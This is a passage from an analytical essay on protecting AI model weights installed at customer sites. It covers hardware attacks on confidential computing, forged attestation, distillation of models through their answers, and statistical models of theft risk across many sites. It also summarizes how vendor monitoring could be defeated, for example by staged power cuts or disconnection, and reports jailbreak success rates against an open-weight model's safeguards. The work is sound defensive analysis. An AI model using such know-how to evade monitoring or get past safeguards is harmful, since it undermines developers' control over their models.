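In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the steps that depend most on the chip. All three require physical access, because the attacker must place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security* (2025) covers the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap. They exposed weaknesses in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used forms of confidential computing. The Battering RAM researchers put the cost of their device at about $50. The Intel processors involved in both attacks were third-generation Xeons with older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

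At the end of October, the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that also works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and its Xeon 6 processors as affected. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results affect nearly all commercially available server versions of the technology. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, which suggested that only a well-funded laboratory could manage it. The TEE.fail researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts.

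Their most serious result was extracting the key used to attest that an Intel machine is genuine, from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign a report certifying any machine as genuine and secure, even one with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a forged report with meaningless fingerprints that still received Intel's highest trust rating, and puts the time required at about 15 minutes.

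Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it were their own. They passed the check and ran AI workloads with no protection, without having to break into NVIDIA's AI chips. The same trick, applied to a model, would undo the first three steps together. The key server would receive a valid report and send the key to a machine that the thief controls, where the thief could decrypt the weights.

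AMD's newest server processors were also vulnerable. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from a malicious operator, but it doesn't protect against a device attached to the wires, and the researchers recovered secret signing keys from a program inside the protected area. They also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating computer holds the same master key in protected hardware. After taking the key from one computer, they could read the whole network's private data. If a developer encrypted its weights with one key for all customers, a thief could likewise take the key at one site and use it to decrypt a file from any other. Using a separate key for each site avoids this and takes little extra work.

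All of these TEE.fail results concern keys rather than the weights of a large model. However, Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory.

Stealing Claude from a bank may take more than $1,000 of equipment, for two reasons. First, TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the researchers had because the machine was theirs. The licensee's staff do not have that control at an AI Factory, so a cleaner with the right equipment could not carry out the attack alone. Second, the researchers attacked Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's technology rather than Nitro. AWS has its own form of attestation, which a forged Intel report would not necessarily satisfy. Google's offer is more directly exposed because it uses Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential computing.

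The lack of a published attack on Nitro v7 is only weak evidence that it is secure. Researchers found the weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's chips partly because they could buy a server, take it apart and fail as often as they needed to. Until recently, Nitro cards stayed mostly in buildings that AWS controlled. AI Factories will put them in many others, and a flaw found at one site could apply to all the others.

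### The makers' reply and the owner of the building

The chipmakers do not dispute the results. Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that its products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position, and SC Media says that neither company intends to issue a fix. A full fix may not be possible on existing chips. Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they write, Intel said that an update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory.

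The makers' argument is reasonable for chips in an ordinary cloud data center, because they designed these products for buildings where the operator provides physical security. A bank that rents a server from AWS worries mainly about hackers, other customers and an AWS employee with too much access. It relies on AWS, which has its own reasons to employ good guards, to keep out anyone who might physically tamper with the hardware.

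When a developer installs a model on a customer's premises, the building that houses the developer's secret belongs to the licensee, one of the parties that the equipment has to keep out. The developer therefore cannot rely on the chipmakers' assumption that somebody trustworthy controls the room. A dishonest licensee could let an expert work on the equipment undisturbed for a whole weekend.

Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in blockchain networks that anyone can join with a machine at home, as long as it passes attestation. The networks' designers used the chips so that nobody would have to trust the operators, while the chipmakers assumed that the operators were trustworthy. The chipmakers' marketing may have added to the confusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says that these companies also promote the technology for small remote sites,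 where physical access is among the main threats, and quotes the security specialist HD Moore criticizing the exclusion of physical attacks.

How much this matters depends on the licensee. An honest bank with a decent server room would still stop most outsiders, because a thief would have to get an expert and equipment into the room and keep everyone else away. The bank's office network, forgotten passwords and most of its contractors would matter much less than at a customer-run site. If the licensee were a government that wanted the model for itself, its own guards would let the expert in. The weakest-site claim therefore still holds for vendor-run equipment, but it applies to the sites' physical security rather than their network security.

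### What monitoring, guards and tamper detection restore

The vendor can make up for some of this by detecting tampering. Someone adding a device to a server's memory would normally have to switch the server off first. At a connected site, AWS could see that a server had shut down unexpectedly and withhold the key until one of its own technicians had inspected the inside of the machine.

But a large installation has hardware failures all the time, and the licensee supplies the electricity. A dishonest licensee could stage a power cut and let the vendor's own procedures restart the machines. To be safe, the vendor would have to treat every unexplained shutdown as a possible attack. An honest customer might then wait days for a technician after each real power cut, so the vendor will face commercial pressure to let the machines restart automatically.

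Tamper detection deals with the same problem inside the machine. Sensors can erase the keys when somebody opens the case, as they do in some payment terminals and in the devices banks use to store keys. This works best in equipment that nobody needs to open. AI servers need frequent repairs, so technicians must have a way to turn the sensors off, which the vendor must also protect.

Guards and cameras keep the expert from being alone with the rack. A bank that refused the outside guards RAND calls for at SL3 might still agree to a locked cage with cameras that send footage directly to the vendor. That would protect better against a physical attack than another ban on logins.

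The vendor can also be stricter about which machines may receive a key. Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, some operators have begun to check a machine's location or to accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places. Without a list of approved processors, a thief might not need to enter the licensee's building. The thief could extract an attestation key from a secondhand server at home, obtain the encrypted weights elsewhere and use the key to forge a report for the key server. A list prevents this, and AWS should be able to keep one easily because it installs every machine in an AI Factory itself. The list helps less against the licensee, whose site contains approved processors.

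Each of these measures works better against outsiders than against a licensee that is prepared to break its contract openly. An alarm is useful only if somebody can act before the weights are stolen. A vendor with a working connection might shut down the machines within seconds, but a licensee planning theft could disconnect them first. The equipment would therefore need to stop automatically and erase its keys when it lost contact for more than a short time. Customers that run a bank or a power grid on the model may not want a lost connection to shut it down.

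### What disconnected sites lose

A disconnected site is permanently out of contact with the vendor, so the equipment cannot treat lost contact as a sign of trouble. The vendor also cannot remotely withdraw a key if the licensee breaks the contract, or quickly remove a flawed software version from the approved list.

Attestation also changes, because the machine has no outside server to report to. The vendor can install a key server on the site, but that server would be in the same building as the machines it checks and would need the same protection. Alternatively, a technician can bring a new key at fixed intervals, with each old key expiring. A licensee who turned the technician away after a dispute would eventually be unable to run the model on the vendor's equipment, but expiring keys would not stop anyone from using weights that had already been extracted.

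Disconnecting a site makes it harder to get the weights out, but it does little to protect the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long and would fit on a slip of paper. Even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the key could be sent out in less than a second. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but at a disconnected site that file may have arrived on physical media, which somebody has to carry, store and eventually destroy. The vendor should guard those media almost as carefully as the machines.

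Google's disconnected version of Gemini therefore relies more on its hardware for protection than the connected AI Factories that Amazon has described for Claude do. Disconnecting the equipment shuts out remote attackers, which may be worth the loss of monitoring if the licensee is trustworthy. But if the licensee wants the weights, its experts can work on the equipment unmonitored between technician visits.

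## The view that extra copies add little to the existing risk

A third view is that losing a copy at a customer's site would usually change little, whereas the weakest-site claim and the case for sealed equipment both rest on the assumption that it would matter a great deal. Thieves can already try to steal the same weights elsewhere, and rivals can get much of a model's ability without stealing anything. Within months, anyone can download a model about as good. The people most likely to do harm with a stolen copy may also be the least able to steal one.

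### The targets thieves already have

Before a bank installs Claude, the model's weights are already stored on Anthropic's own systems and in the data centers of three cloud companies. The bank's copy adds risk only if a thief could steal it after failing everywhere else. If those existing locations are poorly secured, a capable thief will probably get the model even without the bank's copy.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gave some reason to think that leading AI developers' security was weak. She helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. In May 2025 she estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were well below that. Researchers sometimes still had model weights on their laptops. Developers don't publish their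 security levels, so her estimate was an impression from dealing with them, and they have had a year and a half to improve since then.

If she was right, an intelligence agency able to defeat SL3 did not need a customer's site to steal the model. The argument applies less well to criminals, because a developer at SL3 should stop most of them, while a customer-run site at SL2 might let them in. It also gets weaker as developers improve their security, because customer sites then account for more of the remaining risk.

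### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can avoid theft altogether by using distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

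Companies appear to do this on a much larger scale. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and that Moonshot AI took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT to build its Kimi models. Some operators asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, because developers hide that reasoning from customers. When a developer blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another.

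Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. The agencies called it "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside improvements such as better engineering and data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development.

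Distillation also has limits. Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He expects developers to get better at detecting distillation.

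Still, theft may be a poor choice for a company that can get a partial copy through distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. A company that breaks those terms may lose its accounts, whereas executives who order a break-in at a bank could go to prison. Most companies would take that risk only if they badly wanted the capabilities that distillation misses. Intelligence agencies don't face the same choice, since breaking into foreign networks is part of their job.

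### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model is most valuable while nothing comparable is free to download. The newest measurement of that period, dated December 3, 2026, is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index designed to compare models over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the weights became public.

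The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. Mozilla's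 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models could complete.

The true lag between closed and open-weight models may be longer. Epoch AI points out that developers don't always release their best closed models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

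Hacking ability matters more than average ability for some kinds of misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was 6 to 7 months behind.

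These figures allow a rough estimate of what a thief gains. If open-weight models take L months to match a closed model, and the developer installs that model at a customer's site A months after releasing it, a thief who steals it on the day of installation will be ahead of the open-weight models for about L − A months. A later theft shortens the lead.

If a bank installs a general model six months after its release, and open-weight models take four months to match it, an equally good open-weight model has already been available for two months. A thief then gains nothing by stealing the bank's copy. If a ministry installs a model with strong hacking skills one month after its release, and open-weight models take seven months to match it, a thief gains a six-month lead.

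The result depends heavily on which measurement of the lag is right, and just as much on when the model is installed. If the lag is ten months, as the private benchmarks suggest, the thief at the bank has a four-month lead. AWS estimates that setting up a site takes three to six months, which would use up much of the lead if the customer received the model it originally ordered. But the vendor could load a newer model on the last day of setup. If the vendor then updated the site with every new release, A would always be close to zero, and a thief could take the newest model at any time.

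Many thieves would not need the newest model. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, a software company that passes customers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7 percent of the tokens in that traffic in December 2025 and 56 percent in August 2026. If paying customers find these models good enough for most of their work, many criminals probably will too.

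### Who would be helped by a stolen copy

In his exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky raised a concern about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. To contain that threat, he thought developers needed "security that screens off most opportunistic attackers". Small groups lack the skills to break into a well-defended data center, so protection against the most capable attackers would do little more to keep the model from them.

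States have those skills, but they may have less use for the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left out attacks by states that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If both judgments are right, no attacker both needs the model to do harm and is able to steal it.

One problem is that a small group could get the model from someone else who stole it. A crime syndicate could break in and sell copies, or an angry employee could post the file online. A state or company that stole the model for its own advantage would have good reason to keep it secret, so this concern applies mostly to the less skilled thieves whom Karnofsky wanted to keep out.

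Karnofsky's argument also requires every site to keep out attackers less capable than states. Vendor-run equipment can probably do this against attacks over a network. A customer-run site on a factory's ordinary network may not, and a terrorist group could then buy the weights from someone who stole them without any special skill. His reasoning therefore supports a minimum security standard for every site, though a lower one than protection against states would require.

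This view also becomes less reliable as models improve. Karnofsky said that the risk from theft by a host could become appreciable at higher levels of ability, and models have improved considerably since then. According to AISI, two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. A developer would have to reassess the risk for models like these.

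### Safeguards, secrecy and hardware

The most direct objection is that a thief with the weights escapes the developer's refusals and supervision, whereas a distiller must use the developer's monitored service and leaves a record of requests even when successful. The US agencies suggested that developers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but developers could not do this to someone running a stolen copy.

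Defenders of the third view can reply that open-weight models already offer this freedom. In tests for Anthropic, described in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. A distilled model also runs on its maker's own computers, where the developer of the original cannot monitor it. Someone who wants a model without supervision needs to steal one only if open-weight models are not good enough, so the thief again gains only the stolen model's lead over them.

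Hardware is another obstacle. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, but Gillin writes that the largest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A model of that size takes up about 1.5 terabytes when each parameter is rounded to four bits. The best AI chips have roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes of memory each, so a thief would need six to eight of them just to load the model, plus some spare memory to run it.

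Running a stolen model would take about one large server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy but can be rented by the hour. Needing a server would stop many lone criminals but would hardly inconvenience a company, a state or a rich syndicate. Having to set up the software for an unfamiliar model would stop more lone criminals. Individual attacks need not cost much. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices. A thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a data center, but one server might be enough to search for software flaws or plan a single attack.

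### A starting point for rival developers

A rival developer could also train a stolen model further, and the formula L − A does not include this benefit. If the rival's next model builds on the stolen one, the benefit may last long after open-weight models have caught up with the original.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on its predecessor's base model and attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the training that follows the initial, general stage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team this skilled at post-training might do better still if it started from a stronger stolen model. It could also distill that model without limit, since nobody could close the team's account or hide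 the model's reasoning.

But a rival able to do this probably already has a model only a few months behind. To use the stolen model, it would have to adapt its tools to an unfamiliar design and explain any obvious resemblance to the original. The secrets that would help it most may also not be kept at customer sites. Thiergart argues that stolen training methods can speed up a rival's research, and that they are harder to protect than weights because they may be only a few lines of code. A customer's site needs the finished model and the software that runs it, but not the methods used to train it. A rival trying to keep up with the developer would do better to break into the developer itself.

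This reply is strongest when the rivals have plenty of computing power. Chinese developers have less because of American limits on chip exports, and a stolen model would save them part of the work that requires the most chips. The further training could be worth more to them than the few months' lead.

### Models held back as dangerous

The argument largely fails when a developer restricts access to a model because of what it can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as their example.

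A theft in May would have given the thief the model while many of the flaws were still open. A supporter of the third view could say that this would only have brought forward what happened in September anyway, but the developer held the model back to gain those months. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A developer that considers five months important enough to withhold a model from its customers cannot consistently dismiss a thief's five-month lead.

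A developer also cannot count on open-weight models catching up quickly after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its measurements did not predict how soon they would match the jumps of April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". GLM-5.3 followed within about two months, so the wait was fairly short, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

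The damage can also continue after others have caught up. According to an entry in Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. An attacker who had such a model a few months early could break into systems and keep that access. The case is stronger for biological weapons, because a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to produce than a software fix, which a company can make within days or weeks. AISI's results cover only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying them to other abilities, so they give no reason to expect a short lag in biology.

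A developer could avoid much of this by not installing such models on customers' premises. The argument would then still hold for ordinary models, if the developer can tell the two kinds apart before installation. That can be difficult because a thief may be able to train a stolen model further and bring out abilities the developer never tested.

### Small additions at many sites

A theft risk that is negligible at one site may be substantial across fifty. Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of being stolen each year from the developer and its cloud companies, and a 0.2 percent chance of being stolen from each customer site. If these risks are independent, adding one site raises the total to about 10.2 percent, while adding fifty raises it to about 19 percent.

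These numbers are invented, and sites that share the same equipment may not fail independently. Even if the numbers are right, many of the additional thefts might happen too late to matter. If a model stays installed for two years but is better than the free ones for only the first three months, and theft is equally likely at any time, seven out of eight thefts would yield a model no better than the free ones. Customers' sites would then add about 1 percentage point to the risk of a theft that matters, rather than 9. But if the vendor keeps replacing the model with its newest release, nearly all 9 points remain.

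## How the theft risks of many sites combine

The total risk from fifty low-risk sites depends on how thefts at the different sites are related. Taken literally, the weakest-site claim means that the aggregate theft risk (the chance that thieves steal at least one copy, from any location) equals the risk at the worst site. This is sometimes true, but more often the aggregate risk is higher, and a developer that looks only at its worst site will underestimate it.

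There is not yet enough data to estimate these risks reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and installations at customer sites are too new to have a track record. The site risks and sums of money in the examples below are therefore illustrative.

### The limits on the total

Let p₁ be the chance that somebody steals the weights from site 1 in a given year, p₂ the chance for site 2, and so on up to pₙ. The aggregate risk, meaning the chance of a theft from at least one site that year, is at least the largest of these, because a theft from that site is enough on its own. It is at most their sum, because the sum counts a year with thefts from three sites three times, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it.

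If the sites fail independently, the weights stay secret only if every site holds out, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of holding out. The aggregate risk is what remains:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of fifty sites has a 0.5 percent chance of theft per year, the chance that none has a theft in a given year is 0.995 to the fiftieth power, or about 78 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 22 percent. This calculation assumes that the risks at different sites are independent, and the total could be different if they are not.

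| How thefts at the fifty sites are related | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All the sites fall together or none does | 0.5% |
| One year in ten, a capable group goes after the model and each site has a 5% risk; in other years there is no risk | 9% |
| The sites fail independently | 22% |
| No two sites ever fall in the same year | 25% |

Every row has the same average of one theft every four years, and the rows differ only in how much the thefts bunch together. Bunching is good in the case of weights, because the first theft does nearly all the damage. For most hazards it is bad, and an insurer would rather pay for one burned house a year than for fifty at once every fifty years. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, studied this kind of loss, which can happen only once and depends on what several parties do to prevent it.

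The weakest-site claim is exactly true only if thefts never occur at the stronger sites in a year when the weakest one avoids theft, as in the top row. It is nearly true if one site's risk is much greater than the combined risk of all the others, but that site has to be very risky. For example, if 49 sites have a risk of 0.1 percent each, the last has a risk of 5 percent, and thefts at different sites are independent, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Closing the riskiest site would reduce the total to about 4.8 percent, and closing the other 49 instead would reduce it to 5 percent. In general, a site fifty times as risky as each of the others adds roughly as much risk as fifty of them.

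The combined risk also grows with time. If each site has a 0.5 percent chance of theft per year, fifty independent sites have a 53 percent chance of at least one theft within three years. However, a model stolen in the third year may be no better than the free ones.

A single site is often more secure than its weakest defense. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an online essay, argues that well-designed systems have defenses in reserve, as an airplane has a second engine. A thief at one site may have to get past a guard, a locked cage and encryption. If each of these fails one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Extra copies raise the overall risk, however, because a thief needs to get past all the layers at only one site.

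### An attacker who can choose

A thief can look for the easiest target, but the formula for independent sites assumes that theft occurs at each site at its own rate. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who sees how well each location is defended and then attacks just one. The attacker picks the target whose value multiplied by the chance of a successful attack is highest. Bier was writing about terrorism, where a famous building may be worth more to the attacker than an ordinary one. Copies of a model are all worth the same, so a thief mainly has to compare the chances of success.

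The claim that the weakest site determines the overall risk is correct if a well-informed thief can make only one attempt. Suppose that an attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at each of 49 sites and a 40 percent chance at the fiftieth. The thief will choose the fiftieth, so the developer faces a 40 percent risk however much it spends on securing the other 49.

If a thief can make several attempts, the next-weakest sites also matter. If the chances of success at the four weakest sites are 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent, a thief with three attempts has a 57 percent chance of getting the model. If the developer closes the weakest site, the thief can try the next three and still has a 32 percent chance. If the thief can try every site, the formula for independent sites applies again, with the chances of success in place of the yearly risks.

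The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the kind of attack. Bier allowed only one, assuming it would use up the attacker's resources or lead to the attacker's capture. This fits a team that has to smuggle an expert into a locked server room. A hacker working from abroad, however, can fail at a dozen sites and keep trying. But if a site notices a failed attempt and reports it to the developer, the developer can warn the other licensees.

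To pick the weakest site, a thief must know which organizations hold a copy, which model they have, whether a vendor runs the machines and how good the local security is. Companies often announce that they have a copy, but the quality of their security is harder to find out. A thief can probe a site's outward-facing computers remotely, and a former contractor may be able to describe the server room, but the thief might still not learn about a hidden camera.

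Keeping secret which sites are weak can therefore be very valuable. A thief who chose blindly among the fifty sites in the first example would have an average chance of success of about 2.8 percent, compared with 40 percent for a thief who knew which one was weak. This protection is fragile, though, because anyone who stole the developer's inspection reports could use them to rank the sites.

Researchers disagree about whether a defender should keep its defenses secret. Bier concluded that making them public works better, because the defender can then steer the attacker away from the targets the defender values most. That reason doesn't apply to copies of a model, because every copy is equally valuable. Publicity could still deter some thieves. In another version of Bier's model, the attacker can use its resources elsewhere and attacks only if the best target is worth more than those other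 uses. A rival company might settle for distillation if it could see that even the weakest site was hard to steal from, but one visibly weak site would remove that deterrent.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, pointed out that giving weak sites extra protection may show an attacker which sites are weak. For example, if a developer sent guards only to its three weakest sites, the guards would reveal which ones they were. Powell found that when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, this risk generally outweighs the benefit, and the defender should distribute its resources in the same way whichever sites are weak. When weak sites are easier to improve, helping them may be worth the risk. This is probably true of customers' sites, because careless sites lack basic measures that are cheap to add, and outsiders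 would not see most of these measures.

Visible security at one site can protect that licensee without helping the developer, because thieves may go to another site instead. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) point out in *Interdependent Security* that a homeowner who puts up a sign about an alarm sends burglars to the neighbors. If a thief picks one of fifty houses at random and one owner visibly protects theirs, the chance for each of the others rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 49, and the neighborhood has as many burglaries as before. Every licensee's site holds the same model, so a thief who switches sites loses nothing. Kunreuther and Heal contrast the sign with a hidden alarm connected to the police, which may discourage burglars from the whole area because they cannot tell which houses have one. A developer would likewise do well to announce that some of its sites have extra sensors without saying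 which.

### The cost of defending every site

Defending many sites takes a lot of resources, even against an attacker who cannot see the defenses. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker each divide a budget among N targets without seeing the other's choice. Whoever commits more to a target wins it. The defender has to win every target, while the attacker needs only one. Each side can spend more in some rounds than in others, as long as it stays within its budget on average.

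The defender's best strategy is to draw an amount at random and commit that same amount to every target. The attacker's is to put everything into one target picked at random. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender's chance of holding every target is

1 − NY/2X if X is at least NY, and X/2NY if it is less.

A developer protecting N sites does exactly as well as if it had one site to protect and a thief with N times as much money. If the developer spends ten times as much as the thief, it keeps the model safe 95 percent of the time with one site, 50 percent with ten, and 10 percent with fifty. To get back to 95 percent with fifty sites, it would have to spend 500 times as much as the thief.

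Bier's model leads to a similar conclusion, that it is "a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets". As the number of equally attractive targets grows, the chance that an attacker picks any particular one shrinks, while the cost of protecting it stays the same. At some point, protecting them all costs more than it saves. Suppose losing a model would cost the developer $1 billion, and protecting every site would cut the yearly chance of a theft by 5 percentage points. That protection is worth $50 million a year. At $1 million per site a year, it pays for itself only up to fifty sites. Beyond that number, Bier's defender would leave ordinary targets unprotected, because a government can't choose how many cities it has. A developer can stop adding sites instead.

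Both results assume that money spent on one target does nothing for the others, which is true of guards but not of everything a developer can buy. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) studies a defender who faces different kinds of attack on one system, such as phishing and malware, and has resources that work against several of them. Sealed equipment offers a similar advantage across sites, because the vendor pays once to design a machine that nobody can log in to and every licensee benefits. This is a strong economic argument for vendor-run installations, but a mistake in the shared design reaches every site.

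### Flaws that every site shares

A common flaw, meaning a weakness that all sites share because they run the same equipment and software, adds one term to the formula. Let c be the yearly chance that thieves find and use a flaw that opens every site, and let q be each site's own risk, independent of the others. Then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)ᴺ

Customer-run sites that share no software might each have a 0.5 percent risk of theft. Vendor-run sites might each have a risk of only 0.05 percent, plus a 2 percent chance of theft through a flaw they all share. A single vendor-run site would then be about four times as likely to lose the weights as a single customer-run site, so a comparison of one site of each kind would favor the customer-run site. But with fifty sites, the chance of theft from at least one would be 4.4 percent if the vendor ran them and 22 percent if customers did.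 Vendor-run sites would be the safer choice for any group of five or more.

The vendor-run sites would lose their advantage if the chance of the common flaw rose to about 20 percent a year. That chance probably rises with the number of sites, because more people can reach the equipment and a successful attack works at more sites.

Some shared flaws make every site easier to steal from but don't give a thief access on their own. For example, a thief who uses one of the published hardware attacks still has to get into the room. If a new attack of this kind raised each vendor-run site's own risk from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, the total risk would rise from 4.4 to about 24 percent, even though nothing at the sites had changed.

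Using equipment from several vendors usually makes theft of the weights more likely, because a serious flaw in any one vendor's product is enough to expose them. If two vendors' products each have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, a developer that installs the same model on both has an almost 4 percent chance that at least one is flawed. If one product is much better than the other, the developer should consider using it alone. Having several vendors does prevent a single flaw from opening every site, and it helps a company stay in business when one supplier's product fails.

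Sites that share software also have to install security fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, and AI models such as GLM-5.3 can already turn published fixes into working attacks. The model stays exposed until every site has installed the fix.

The time until the last site installs a security update gets longer as sites are added, even if no licensee is unusually careless. Suppose each site's delay is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of a week, so that most delays are short and a few are long. The slowest of ten sites will then take about 20 days on average, and the slowest of fifty about a month. Attackers have exploited such delays in other software that customers run themselves. A vendor with remote access could update every connected site in one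 night, although a malicious update would spread just as quickly. Updating disconnected sites would take longer.

### Dividing a risk budget

A developer can also start with the highest aggregate risk it will accept for a model, its risk budget, and work out how much of it each site may use. If the limit is R and N independent sites have equal shares, each site may have a risk of 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N), which is very close to R divided by N. The figures below assume a limit of 1 percent a year.

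| Number of sites | Risk allowed at each site per year | Equivalent to one theft at a site every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 50 | 0.02% | 5,000 years |
| 200 | 0.005% | 20,000 years |

The standard that each site must meet therefore rises with the number of sites. A bank's server room may be secure enough when the developer has ten licensees but not when the developer has fifty, even if the bank has changed nothing. Under a rule that holds every site to the same fixed standard, like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the total risk of theft grows as sites are added. To prevent that, the developer would have to tighten the standard for existing licensees too, and their contracts may not allow it.

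Sites need not get equal shares of the risk budget. A site with a risk of 0.5 percent would use half of it, leaving about 0.01 percent for each of the other 49. If every site had a risk of 0.5 percent, the budget would cover only two sites. The chance of a flaw common to all sites must be subtracted from the budget first. A 0.6 percent chance of such a flaw would leave roughly 0.008 percent for each of fifty sites, and a chance above 1 percent would exceed the budget on its own.

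If the theft risk at the developer's own data centers and cloud hosts already exceeds the limit, the developer can't add any customer sites and stay within it. It can then set a separate limit for the risk that customer sites add, but it should say so, because readers would otherwise take "1 percent" to be the total risk.

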